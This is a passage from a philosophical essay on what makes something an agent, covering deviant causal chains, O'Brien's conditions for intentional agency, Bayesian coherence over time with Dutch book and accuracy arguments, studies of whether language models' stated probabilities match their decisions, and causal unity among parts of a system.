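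This deals with Davidson's climber, but not with every variation of the case. Imagine that when a climber wants to let go with his left hand, the wish unnerves him in a way that makes only that hand go limp, and the more urgent the wish, the faster this happens. The movement closely matches his wishes, but he is still losing his grip rather than letting go. In another familiar kind of counterexample, a scientist reads the climber's intentions from his brain and moves his hand by remote control to match them. The movements are fully sensitive to the climber's reasons, but the scientist seems to be the one making them. This case is less clear, because if a machine did the scientist's job automatically, many people would call it a prosthesis and say that the climber was acting.

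The requirement can also be too strict. A patient who can only twitch one finger, always in the same way, is still acting when they twitch it to answer a question. Their reasons affect whether the finger moves but not how it moves. If that much sensitivity to reasons is enough, then the climber's loss of grip also meets the requirement, because it would not have happened without his wish to be rid of the weight.

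Another proposal is that mental states must guide a movement as well as start it. O'Brien cites John Bishop as one philosopher who emphasises guidance. Someone reaching for a cup will correct the path of their hand if a passer-by nudges it. By contrast, the climber's nervousness would not have made him work the rope free if it had caught on his glove.

Guidance explains more than sensitivity does, but some actions, such as snapping one's fingers, are over too quickly for any correction. A defender could say that the agent sets up the whole movement in advance, but would then have to explain what setting it up in the right way involves. The scientist also remains a problem, because they could correct the hand whenever it strayed from what the climber intended. Correction is also not enough by itself, since the pupils adjust continually to the light and this is not something anyone does. The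 corrections have to come from the agent's intention, but even then the intention could in principle produce each of them through a fresh attack of nerves.

Davidson was pessimistic about explaining the right kind of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that the standard theory is best understood as giving only necessary conditions for agency. Alvin Goldman had proposed in 1970 that the explanation was a job for science rather than philosophy. Physiologists might discover how human intentions normally produce movements, and we could then treat other routes as deviant. This would not help much with a machine or an unfamiliar animal, because we would first need to know which of its normal processes amounted to control.

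### The disappearing agent

Some critics think that no improvement to the causal chain could be enough. On the standard theory, when a woman waves to a friend, her belief and desire lead to an intention, and the intention makes her arm move. The critics object that this is only a list of events that occur in her and leaves out her waving. Philosophers including Jennifer Hornsby and Thomas Nagel have pressed this disappearing-agent objection against the theory as a whole.

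David Velleman's 1992 version is narrower. Like Frankfurt, he was interested in people who disown the desires that move them. Frankfurt's smoker might give in to the craving and feel like a bystander to their own behaviour. Velleman argued that because someone could disown any ordinary desire, beliefs and desires do not "add up to the agent's being involved". Without rejecting causation by mental events, he looked for a motive that an agent could not disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether they have good reason to follow a craving is already moved by this desire to act on reasons.

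Alfred Mele replied that a desire can't stand in for an agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these. He also thought that Velleman had mistaken taking part badly for not taking part at all. This seems right about the smoker, who found the cigarettes and lit one. Mele suggested that Velleman's problem was one of a "shrinking agent", since the smoker lacks self-control or wholeheartedness, which the standard theory was never meant to explain.

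Mele's reply does not answer the broader objection, which also applies to wholehearted actions. Defenders of the standard theory deny that it leaves out the agent. People still digest their food even though digestion can be explained as a series of chemical events. Similarly, the woman's waving may simply consist in her mental states causing and guiding the movement of her arm, and she is involved from the start because those mental states are hers.

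This reply works well in the woman's case because nobody doubts that the thoughts are hers. It is less useful when we don't know whether a system is an agent. A factory might contain a device with a goal-like state that starts one of the machines. To conclude that the factory acted, we would have to show that the state belonged to the factory as a whole and not only to the device.

Agent-causal theorists such as Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor hold instead that the woman herself, a lasting thing and not an event, causes her action, and that no account of events causing other events can replace this fact. In 1952 C. D. Broad objected that the timing of the action then becomes mysterious. The woman existed for years before she waved, so her existence doesn't explain why she waved at noon. If we add that she had just caught sight of her friend, we are explaining the action by an event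 again. Other critics argue that things have causal powers because of their properties, so causation by an agent is really causation by events. Agent-causal theorists insist that their view is compatible with a scientific picture of the world. Even if it is, they still need to explain how we can tell whether a cat or a computer has the special power they attribute to people.

Nagel and Christine Korsgaard reject both kinds of theory. They think we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone who has to act, and that no theory of causes will explain it. Many philosophers find this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain how anyone controls their actions in a world where events cause every movement.

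### O'Brien's conditions and the 80 per cent computer

O'Brien works in the opposite direction, starting with modest conditions on intentional agency and adding to them until a creature that meets them seems to be more than a place where causes operate.

Her first requirement, Purposefulness, is a capacity for purposeful behaviour. Such behaviour has a structure, so some events count as parts of it and others as disruptions. Behaviour can be purposeful without a purpose in mind, as when people whistle while they work without aiming at anything further. The Intentional condition adds the familiar requirement that states such as beliefs and desires help to generate and guide the behaviour. These states then also help to explain it.

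A bee that detects nectar and flies towards it seems to qualify as an agent. But if she would keep trying to reach the nectar despite abundant evidence of an impassable barrier, she would fail the two conditions that excluded the wasp, which O'Brien calls Flexibility and Rational revision. Flexibility requires only a capacity for flexible behaviour, because people with compulsions can be agents even when they behave rigidly.

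The next condition, Desire, changes how the bee's behaviour begins. In O'Brien's example, detecting nectar directly triggers the flight. If the bee also desired nectar, evidence that it was out of reach could suppress the desire and free her from pointless effort. The desire would also make her less dependent on her immediate surroundings, since part of the cause of her flight would be inside her.

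O'Brien thinks the bee would still have very little independence if biology had simply given her the desire and the environment determined when it was active. She would be a "site" of causal processes rather than a source of them. The same would be true of a machine whose designer had installed its desire. O'Brien therefore adds Independence, which requires some causal independence from desires that come from biology or a designer.

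She then describes a computer that appears to meet all these conditions. Its belief-like and desire-like states explain its purposeful behaviour. When it is in a certain informational state, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will suppress a desire-like state that its designer gave it, and a 20 per cent chance that the desire-like state will motivate and guide its behaviour. The designer therefore does not directly determine which will happen.

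O'Brien doubts that the computer exercises any control. She adds a condition, Source, which requires an intentional agent to have capacities that allow it to control its purposeful behaviour. Varying the chance of suppression supports her doubt. At 50 per cent, the computer would be harder to predict but no more in control. At 100 per cent, the designer's rule would determine the outcome every time, so the computer would lose its independence. It would not lose any control, because chance had never given it any.

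A different computer might suppress the desire-like state only when it works out that acting on it would drain the battery it needs for something more important. Someone who knew its goals might predict its behaviour perfectly, but it still looks more in control than O'Brien's computer, because what it does depends on its assessment of the situation. For the same reason, unpredictability is a poor sign of agency in real systems. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. The fact that the developer doesn't determine which answer will appear does not show that the model does.

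O'Brien leaves open what would satisfy Source. Defenders of event causation can say that her computer seems passive only because its psychology is so simple, and that it would no longer seem passive if richer states guided its behaviour from moment to moment. Agent-causal theorists would expect the problem to return however many states were added. The battery-saving computer gives some support to the defenders of event causation, since a better connection among its states was enough to make it look less passive. One can still ask whether the whole computer or only one of its parts made the assessment.

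### Candidates for what is missing

These cases suggest several things that a system might need in addition to beliefs and desires:

- It may need a reliable way for its mental states to control what it does. The Weather Watchers have no such connection, and the climber's nerves are a poor substitute for one.
- It may need to be conscious. O'Brien tentatively suggests that every intentional agent has a first-person perspective that helps to guide its actions, though she allows that there may be artificial agents without one. Consciousness is clearly not enough, because the Weather Watchers have it.
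- Its states may have to fit together over time. An intention can guide a movement only if it lasts while the movement continues and takes account of new information. Some philosophers ask for a similar continuity in an agent's credences.
- Its parts may have to work as a unit, so that a desire in one of them counts as a desire of the whole system.
- Its goals may have to agree well enough that it does not keep undoing its own work.
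- It may need the capacity to decide between courses of action that seem open to it. O'Brien considers this condition too, but thinks that it may pick out only one kind of intentional agent.
- It may need the capacity to learn. A system that had changed its goals in the light of its own experience would depend less on its designer, and for a better reason than chance.

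## Whether credences that cohere over time make an agent

Actions take time, so they seem to require some continuity in the agent's view of the world. Someone pouring tea, for example, has to stay fairly confident that the cup is under the spout. Bayesian philosophers have a precise account of this continuity for credences, which they usually present as a standard that rational people should meet. A bolder proposal is that meeting the standard turns a series of momentary states into an agent. This would help people who study artificial systems, because it is easier to measure something like a program's credences than to find out whether the program wants anything.

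### Coherence at a time and over time

A person's credences cohere at a time if they obey the axioms of probability. No credence can be less than 0, a certainty must have credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible things will happen must equal the sum of the credences in each. So someone with coherent credences is never more confident of something than of what it implies. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern use the example of NASA's Perseverance rover, which had not yet launched in 2018. Someone who was then 40 per cent confident that it would launch and 60 per cent confident that it would land on Mars had incoherent credences, because the rover couldn't land there without launching.

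Coherence over time means updating by conditionalization. If someone becomes certain of E and learns nothing else, their new credence in any proposition H must equal their old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

The formula applies only if P_old(E) is greater than 0. It requires people to adopt the credence in H that they already had on the supposition that E was true.

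Suppose Maria has a credence of 0.4 that the rover will launch and 0.3 that it will land. The rover can't land without launching, so her credence that it will do both is also 0.3. Her credence in landing given launch is therefore 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. If she conditionalizes when she hears of the launch, her credence in landing will rise to 0.75.

### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone is willing to accept but that together lose money whatever happens. The argument assumes that credences set the prices at which people will bet. For example, a person with a credence of 0.4 in launch will pay up to $40 for a bet that returns $100 if the rover launches, and will sell the same bet for $40 or more. The man with incoherent credences will sell a $100 bet on launch for $45 and buy a $100 bet on landing for $55. These bets leave him $10 down, and he can win the second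 only if he loses the first, so he cannot recover the $10.

Maria's credences cohere at each moment, so a bookie who wants a guaranteed profit from her has to bet with her at two times. Before the launch, the bookie buys a bet from her for $30 that returns $75 if the rover launches, and sells her a bet for $30 that returns $100 if it lands. Both prices are fair by her credences. She breaks even if the rover doesn't launch, loses $75 if it launches and crashes, and gains $25 if it lands. In effect, she has paid $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the rover lands and is called off if it never launches.

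The rover launches, and Maria's credence in landing becomes 0.5 instead of 0.75. She will now accept $50 for a bet that costs her $100 if the rover lands. If it lands, her earlier gain of $25 plus the new $50 leaves her $25 short of the $100 she owes. If it crashes, the $50 reduces her earlier loss of $75 to $25.

If the rover had never launched, Maria would still have broken even, so the bookie adds a small side bet at the start. Easwaran and Stern do not specify its size, but one that costs $10 and returns $25 if the rover launches would work. It is fair at a credence of 0.4, and it makes her total loss $10 in every case.

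| Maria's bets | No launch | Launch and crash | Launch and landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells launch bet for $30 | +$30 | −$45 | −$45 |
| Buys landing bet for $30 | −$30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Buys side bet for $10 | −$10 | +$15 | +$15 |
| After the launch, sells landing bet for $50 | no bet | +$50 | −$50 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

The bookie has to know in advance that Maria's credence will end up too low. If it were going to end up above 0.75, the bookie would reverse the bets. If nobody could predict the direction, the bookie could not guarantee a profit. So the argument applies only to people who follow another updating rule or who depart from conditionalization in a predictable direction.

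Hardly anyone meets a bookie like this, but defenders of the argument use bets as a simple model of ordinary decisions, such as whether to move to Pasadena for a job worth having only if the rover launches. Credences affect how much a person will risk in such decisions, and someone with incoherent credences can make a series of choices that is bound to leave them worse off by their own standards.

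### The accuracy argument

Some philosophers think credences should be judged by how close they come to the truth, regardless of what they lead people to do. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if false) and adds up the results. The man with credences of 0.4 in launch and 0.6 in landing will score 0.52 if both happen, 0.52 if neither does, and 0.72 if the rover launches and crashes. With a credence of 0.5 in each, he would score 0.5 in all three cases. He can see that these other credences would be more accurate whatever happened, without knowing anything about rockets. On this measure, every incoherent set of credences has an alternative that is more accurate whatever happens, and no coherent set does.

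The same measure favours conditionalization. Before the launch, Maria can compare two plans for what to believe about landing if the rover launches. By her present credences, planning for a credence of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, and planning for 0.75 has a better one, 0.1875. But this shows only that she should plan to conditionalize. It does not explain what is wrong with her credence if she abandons that plan after the launch.

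In 2020, R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew gave an argument that covers both times by adding the inaccuracy of a person's earlier credences to the inaccuracy of their later ones. Easwaran and Stern point out that the argument works only if this total matters. It is not obvious why Maria's time slices (Maria as she is at each moment) should care about their combined accuracy when two strangers need not care about theirs.

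### Christensen's couple

David Christensen had raised a similar difficulty for Dutch books in 1991. He imagined that his credence in rain was 25 per cent and his wife's was 50 per cent. A bookie bets him $1 against his $3 that it will rain, and bets his wife $2 against her $2 that it will not. Each of them considers their own bet fair. If it rains, he loses $3 and she wins $2. If it stays dry, he wins $1 and she loses $2. Either way, the couple loses $1.

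The bookie has guaranteed the couple a loss by betting with each of them, just as the other bookie did by betting with Maria at two different times. Yet Christensen thought it obvious that a husband and wife may reasonably disagree about the weather. He concluded that if a guaranteed loss doesn't show that the couple's credences ought to cohere with each other, it doesn't show that one person's earlier and later credences ought to cohere either.

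In 2013 Darrell Rowbottom drew the opposite conclusion from the same case. If a couple share their money and can easily talk, he argued, it is irrational for them to go on making bets that are certain to cost them money. He added that he consults his wife before investing their joint savings. He took the example to show that the demand for coherence sometimes applies to two people, so the example does not discredit the same demand on one person.

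Christensen's judgement seems right for people chatting about the weather, and Rowbottom's for people spending shared money. Easwaran and Stern accept both. In their version, a couple waiting in the car park can disagree about rain without harm. Once they are in the shop buying dinner, though, she might choose strawberries and cheese for a picnic because she expects sun, while he chooses a joint to roast by the fire because he expects rain. They would then have paid for two meals but could eat only one. If they had talked first, they might have bought pasta, which would suit any weather.

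Easwaran and Stern conclude that time slices ought to cohere if they share a value that coherence would serve and can share information and coordinate, whether they belong to one person or several. They illustrate these conditions with American politicians. Paul is 2/3 confident that the stock market will rise, and takes a gamble that gains his party one point in the polls if it does and loses two if it falls. Mitch, a colleague in the same party, is only 1/3 confident and makes the reverse gamble, so the party is bound to lose a point. They ought to have coordinated. But Paul has no such reason to agree with Nancy, who belongs to the other party and would be glad to see his party lose. It is also not irrational for him to differ from Sheldon, a donor with the same aims, because the law forbids them to discuss strategy.

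Easwaran and Stern argue that even if Paul and Mitch need only a common plan, making one would in effect require a shared credence. Paul and Mitch can't know in advance what options each of them will face, so to be ready for every option, they would have to agree on how much it is worth risking for a given gain, which amounts to sharing a credence.

### Rationality at a single moment

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss go further than Christensen. In work published in 2015, both argued that what it is rational for someone to believe or do at a given time depends only on their mental states at that time. A person's rationality over a lifetime then depends only on how rational their time slices are, with no further requirement that the slices cohere with one another.

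Hedden's reasons include puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a traveller and creates two exact copies in different cities. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the traveller, but both copies know what evidence they have. It would be strange if they had to settle whether they were the traveller before working out how confident to be that it will rain. Hedden also thinks past credences can't bind people who have no access to them.

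Hedden can say that Maria's total evidence supports one particular credence, and that if it supported 0.75 on landing given launch, then her credence of 0.5 after the launch is a mistake at the moment she has it, whatever she thought earlier. This assumes that evidence always supports exactly one credence, which many philosophers deny. If several credences are permissible, someone could switch among them every minute without being irrational at any moment. Easwaran and Stern better explain what is wrong with this switching, at least when it would ruin a project the person is in the middle of.

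All these philosophers are discussing what rational people should be like. They disagree about whether a person's credences at one time should cohere with their credences at another, but none of their arguments requires the claim that coherence makes something an agent.

### Whether coherence is sufficient

To test that further claim, suppose that Tomas, a stranger on another continent, happened to have the same credences as Maria before the launch. He conditionalizes and arrives at a credence of 0.75 in landing. Maria's credences before the launch cohere perfectly with Tomas's after it, and a bookie who bet first with her and then with him could not exploit the pair in the way described above. But nobody would think that the earlier Maria and the later Tomas together make up an agent.

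A defender of the proposal could say that this coherence is only a coincidence, and that the later credences must result from the earlier ones. That is a sensible amendment, but it adds a causal condition to coherence, and it still isn't enough. If Christensen and his wife discuss every forecast and so always arrive at the same credence in rain, their agreement is not a coincidence, but they may still spend the day on separate errands with nothing to decide together. They begin to look like a single agent when they plan a meal, because they combine their information and settle on one thing to buy. Their credences are the same in both situations, so the difference must come from something else.

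A simple weather program makes the same point without involving people. Engineers use the word "filter" for a program that keeps a running estimate of something it cannot observe directly. Suppose that one starts each morning with a probability of 0.3 for rain by evening. Its designers have told it that air pressure falls on 80 per cent of the days when it will rain and on 20 per cent of the days when it won't. When the pressure falls, it calculates

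P(rain | fall) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

and shows the result on a screen. The program conditionalizes perfectly, and each estimate results from the one before. It never chooses anything, and it would behave in the same way if nobody ever looked at the screen.

Coherence over time is not sufficient for agency, whether or not the numbers in the filter are credences. On the view behind Dutch book arguments, credences guide action, and the filter's numbers may not qualify because they don't guide anything the program does. But if a number is a credence only when it guides an agent's choices, a system has to be an agent before its credences can cohere, so coherence can't explain why it is one. On the view behind accuracy arguments, credences are attempts to represent the truth, so the filter may well have them, which would make it a counterexample. Strawson's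 Weather Watchers, who can't act at all, could also be flawless Bayesians about tomorrow's snow.

### Whether coherence is necessary

A person who updates only by conditionalization can't forget what they learn, because learning E sets their credence in E to 1 and further conditionalizing can't lower it. A man who can't remember where he left his keys an hour ago has therefore failed to cohere over time, but he is clearly acting when he searches the house for them. Everyone forgets things, so if perfect coherence over time were necessary for agency, no human would be an agent.

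More severe memory loss does not change this. A patient who forgets every conversation within minutes can still make a sandwich or refuse a visitor. Easwaran and Stern argue that such a person's distant time slices may be under no pressure to cohere, because no information can pass between them. They find temporary forgetting harder, as when someone drinks too much and may be unable to recall the evening, though their earlier self could have prevented this by drinking less. Whether the later self "could" have cohered depends on whether we consider that self alone or the whole series of time slices, and Easwaran and Stern allow that each reading gives a different conception of rationality. On both readings, the drinker is an agent the next morning.

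A change of values raises a slightly different issue. Saul sets out for Damascus to persecute Christians and becomes one on the way. Conditionalization is a rule about credences, so he could change everything he cares about and still update perfectly. But Easwaran and Stern argue that he may no longer have a reason to keep his beliefs in line with those of his earlier self, whom he can regard as an opponent, much as Paul regards Nancy. Some might say there was one agent before the conversion and a different one after it. Even so, each of them acts, and their failure to cohere with each other doesn't make either less of an agent.

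People may even have reasons to depart from conditionalization. Easwaran and Stern imagine Angela, a chemist, Lutheran and political party leader. Her laboratory, church and party disagree about various things, and she shares a project with each. If she always conditionalizes, her credences will cohere perfectly with her past ones but rather badly with each group's. She might achieve more coherence overall by letting her opinions shift a little depending on which group she is with. Easwaran and Stern do not say which course is rational, but Angela would be an agent either way.

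Some continuity may still be necessary. The person pouring tea would never fill the cup if their credence that it was there changed at random several times a second. But a task requires only that the few credences relevant to it stay roughly stable while it lasts. O'Brien's cat, who stops stalking a pigeon when a dog appears, has that much continuity, but we have no reason to think she updates according to the formula.

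### A standard for agents or a definition of them

The claim that agents ought to be coherent is different from the claim that coherence makes them agents. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between being irrational and being arational. Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail to meet a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because the standard doesn't apply to it. If incoherence prevented a system from being an agent, any sufficiently incoherent system would be arational, and we could no longer criticise it for being irrational.

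Easwaran and Stern clearly make only the claim about rationality. They hold that credences should cohere because of their role in practical or epistemic agency, the control of behaviour or beliefs in pursuit of a goal. In their account, the shared goal and the ability to coordinate come first and explain why coherence is worth having.

Some philosophers think a degree of coherence is part of having a mind. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein describes the most radical form of instrumentalism, on which a system has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour conforms to all the axioms of decision theory. For a system that conforms, having particular credences and values is just being describable by them. Goldstein thinks this view is too strong, since human preferences break the axioms too. More moderate instrumentalists attribute to a system the credences and values that fit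 most of its behaviour. Realists such as Fodor also expect beliefs to mostly follow the rules of logic.

These views require coherence at a time, or something close to it, and don't mention conditionalization. The radical version also starts from preferences among actions, so it applies only to things that already choose. It doesn't support the idea that a sequence of well-updated numbers would be an agent. The closest thing to a defence of that idea comes from research on language models.

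### Betz and Richardson's small models

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson described neural language models as "epistemic agents" because of how the models' credences behaved. They trained small models from scratch on texts in an artificial language whose only statements were that one item came before or after another, so they knew exactly what each model had read and what followed from it.

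Every training text was consistent, but the models' credences were not coherent. Some models broke more than 15 per cent of the constraints requiring that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. Betz and Richardson then had the models write their own texts and trained them on these. As this further training continued, the credences came closer to conforming to both logic and the probability axioms.

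In the last stage, Betz and Richardson tested updating by giving each model a statement that contradicted something it had confidently accepted, then continuing the self-training. The models came to accept the new statement fully and changed related credences to fit. Once a model accepts a new statement E, conditionalization requires its credence in any other statement H to match its old credence in H given E. Many credences moved in that direction, but the models' conditional credences also changed, which violates the rule. Betz and Richardson concluded that the models were "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". When they trained models on the new statement alone, without the self-generated texts, the credences became badly incoherent.

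Betz and Richardson use "epistemic agent" to mean something that holds beliefs and acquires knowledge. Their models had no goals beyond the ones built into training, and their only task was to complete sentences about an order. They resemble the weather filter, except that they learned their approximate coherence instead of having it programmed in. The experiment is good evidence that training on text can produce something like Bayesian updating, but it doesn't show that Bayesian updating is a way of acting.

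### Tests on recent models

More recent studies examine whether the probabilities that models report are related to their choices. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at various tasks and let them decide which contracts to take on. The models chose approximately as a rational person would if they believed the models' own estimates and valued higher profits. The estimates could still be wrong, since people can act sensibly on mistaken credences.

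Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients from four medical domains. In one conversation they asked a model for the probability that the patient had a certain condition, and in a separate one they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability captures all the model's information about whether the patient has the condition, also knowing the model's decision should not help anyone predict whether the patient has it.

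All sixteen combinations of model and domain failed this test, so the models' choices contained information missing from their reported probabilities. The failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by about 5 per cent on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning setting, compared with about 15 per cent for Llama. In another test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether the choices shifted in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the sixteen combinations, and only one combination showed a clear violation.

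A third test comes closer to measuring coherence over time. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of having heart disease and a 50 per cent chance of being over 60. When the prompt includes the fact that the patient is over 60, the model puts the chance of heart disease at 50 per cent, and when the prompt includes the fact that the patient is younger, it puts the chance at 20 per cent. The average of these two answers is 35 per cent. Someone with coherent credences who meant to conditionalize would have started at 35 per cent, because their present credence must equal the average of the credences they might come to have, weighted by how likely each is. Yamin and colleagues found that the models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical program used for comparison. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one. However,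 the test compares answers given with and without an extra fact, and does not track how a model's answer changes when the fact is added during a single conversation.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for a common cause behind a model's answers to different questions. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is lying in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked sixteen questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision that ought to depend on one. They then used some of the answers to estimate a single number, which they treated as the model's underlying degree of belief, and predicted the remaining answers from it.

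For the strongest models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Stronger and weaker models also differed when Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice in several ways. A rule to act if the probability is above one third, a warning that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at two to one should all lead to the same decision. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was called a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that people are also inconsistent in these ways, and we do not usually conclude that they have no beliefs.

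These results support using credences to explain what strong models do, at least in simple decisions with two possible answers. They do not show coherence over time, because Smolin and Wilder did not test whether a model's later answers followed from its earlier ones by conditionalization.

One of their experiments does bear on what the credences belong to. They had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two runs of one model can therefore reach different credences from the same information, as Christensen and his wife might after reading the same forecast.

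### Whether language models must be incoherent

Goldstein argues that language models' answers will never be fully coherent, however much the models improve, because they choose each word by its probability, either always taking the most probable word or picking one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Goldstein assumes that an ideal model's probabilities for different answers fit together according to what the answers mean, and that the model remains uncertain which answer to a question about likelihood is right.

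Suppose that A and B are incompatible and that the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| Hypothesis | Probability the model gives it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A system that always gives the most probable answer will say, in separate conversations, that A is 30 per cent likely and B is 40 per cent likely, following the first hypothesis. It will say that "A or B" is 30 per cent likely, because the other two hypotheses both give that figure and their combined probability is 0.6. Each hypothesis is coherent, but the three answers together are not. If the system bets accordingly, it will buy a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, then sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so it loses $40. A person who was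 unsure among the same hypotheses would average them and answer 21, 25 and 46 per cent, which is coherent.

Goldstein constructs a similar case for preferences. If the model spreads its probability over several rankings of three options, its most probable answers can rank A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone could then charge it a small fee for each exchange and return it to the option it started with, which philosophers call a money pump. Picking answers at random is worse, because the system may contradict itself when asked the same question twice.

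The arithmetic is correct, but the word "never" in Goldstein's title depends on the two assumptions. The assumption about meaning is doubtful for any system whose words are its actions. A doctor who is 60 per cent confident that a patient has pneumonia says "probably pneumonia" every time someone asks, rather than "pneumonia" 60 per cent of the time. Likewise, a model could answer "21 per cent" almost every time while its internal states represented all three hypotheses. Goldstein allows that something like this is conceivable, but argues that training works against it, because text written by many people contains many different answers to the same question, and a model that predicts text well will spread its probability among them.

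This defence is much weaker for models trained further by reinforcement. Goldstein mentions such training only in a footnote, where he calls it irrelevant to his argument. His arithmetic does apply to any system that meets his assumptions, however it was trained, but the training matters a great deal to whether a system meets them. If the reward favours one coherent set of answers, the model can learn to give that set even if people's writing is full of disagreement.

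The change need not be large. By Goldstein's own account, a system that always gives its most probable answer is incoherent in this way only if every hypothesis has a probability below one half. If training raised the first hypothesis in the table from 0.4 to 0.6, the system would answer 30, 40 and 70 per cent. A system that picks its answers at random would need to come much closer to certainty. Many training methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its original probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues note, and this would preserve some of the variety. Raters might also reward answers that each sound sensible but don't add up. So reinforcement makes coherence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

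Models that have gone through such training are still not perfectly coherent in the tests by Yamin and colleagues. We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement in stronger models is due to reinforcement, because these models also differ from the weaker ones in size and many other ways.

Goldstein uses his argument to question whether language models have beliefs and desires. He thinks people roughly follow their beliefs and desires but are sometimes incoherent because noise or particular biases divert them. A language model, he says, follows its word probabilities, so we don't need beliefs or desires to explain why its answers conflict. This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Dennett's reply about predicting people from physics also applies to predicting a model from its word probabilities. Smolin and Wilder also found that their single number could predict a strong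 model's decisions in areas and forms of question that they had not used to fit the predictions, as we would expect if the model mostly acts on its beliefs with some noise. Goldstein himself calls for measurements of how often models are incoherent, and the best current ones suggest that models are not incoherent enough to rule out beliefs.

His argument also applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations. If a model has said in the same conversation that A is 30 per cent likely and B 40 per cent, those answers are part of its input when someone asks about "A or B", so it can work out that the answer must be 70 per cent. Goldstein therefore suggests that the agent, if there is one, may belong to a single conversation rather than to the model as a whole. He proposes that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system, but acknowledges that a system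 with a record of its earlier trades might avoid them. Rowbottom and his wife similarly protect their savings by telling each other what they are about to do.

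## How causal unity makes many parts one agent

Rowbottom and his wife can invest their savings as one person would because each finds out what the other knows before they bet. The parts of a single person also have to share information. When a driver's eyes pick up a red light, that information has to reach whatever controls the foot on the brake. O'Brien calls intentional agents "a kind of causal unit", and this kind of unity would help explain whether the factory has the goal-like state of a device inside it. The state belongs to the factory as a whole only if it is connected in the right way to the factory's other parts.

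### What causal unity is

A system has causal unity if its parts and moments pass information to one another and jointly control what it does. One part passes information to another when the second can use what the first has registered. The parts jointly control the system's behaviour when it depends on what several of them have registered and they resolve any conflict between them while producing it.

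Causal unity requires more than parts that affect each other. Suppose one computer runs two chess programs, each playing a different opponent over the internet. When the first program searches deeply, it leaves less processor time for the second, which may then miss a good move. Each program affects the other's play, but neither can use the other's results. If programs can be players at all, these are two players, even though they share a machine and could run identical code.

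Being in one place does not unify people either. *Hierarchical Agency*, an online dialogue about agents composed of smaller agents, suggests the example of a crowd in a shopping centre, which has no real coordination or joint decision-making. Agreement is also not enough, because the two programs might evaluate every position identically, just as the strangers Maria and Tomas had identical credences about the rover, and still not affect each other's decisions.

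If the programs play each other, each uses the other's moves as information, but they are still two players, because each controls its own moves and tries to defeat the other's plans. A programmer could turn them into one player by having them play White together, with their scores for each legal move added up and the move with the highest total played. A threat that only one program notices can then change the move they make together. In ordinary chess, a single player plans the moves and uses the pieces as a kind of body. Kofman, Campitelli and Levin, in *Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence*, split up this single player by making the individual pieces the agents.

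### Control by the whole system

On the simplest account, whether many parts make one agent depends only on how they are organised. We take something the system does, such as moving a hand, and identify the parts that pass on information that affects the movement. If those parts produce the movement together, rather than one of them producing it alone, the movement belongs to the system they form.

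John Hyman holds that a person acts when a change results from the integrated operation of their cognitive and motor systems, whereas only a part of the person digests food. An obvious difficulty for this theory is that people can do sums in their heads without moving. *On Action and Integration* argues that the theory fits badly with certain kinds of mental action, and proposes that the relevant integration is the kind the executive system provides. Psychologists use this term for the processes that keep a goal in mind, direct attention and hold back distracting responses.

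In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard gives a practical reason to expect such unity. People often want incompatible things but end up doing one rather than another, so something must resolve the conflict. No single part has to be in charge of the others. For example, the two programs playing White resolve their conflicts by addition.

However, the organisational account sets a low standard. A thermostat meets it, because its sensor passes information to its switch and together they control the heating. We can use this kind of causal unity to identify which parts would make up an agent if there were one, but not to establish that there is one. Two accounts that start from living things require more.

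### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Longin's three conditions for minimal agency come from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). They call them individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and test them on five cases:

| Case | Is it a distinct individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
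| A gas in a container | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A kitten whose mother moves it closer to warm it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

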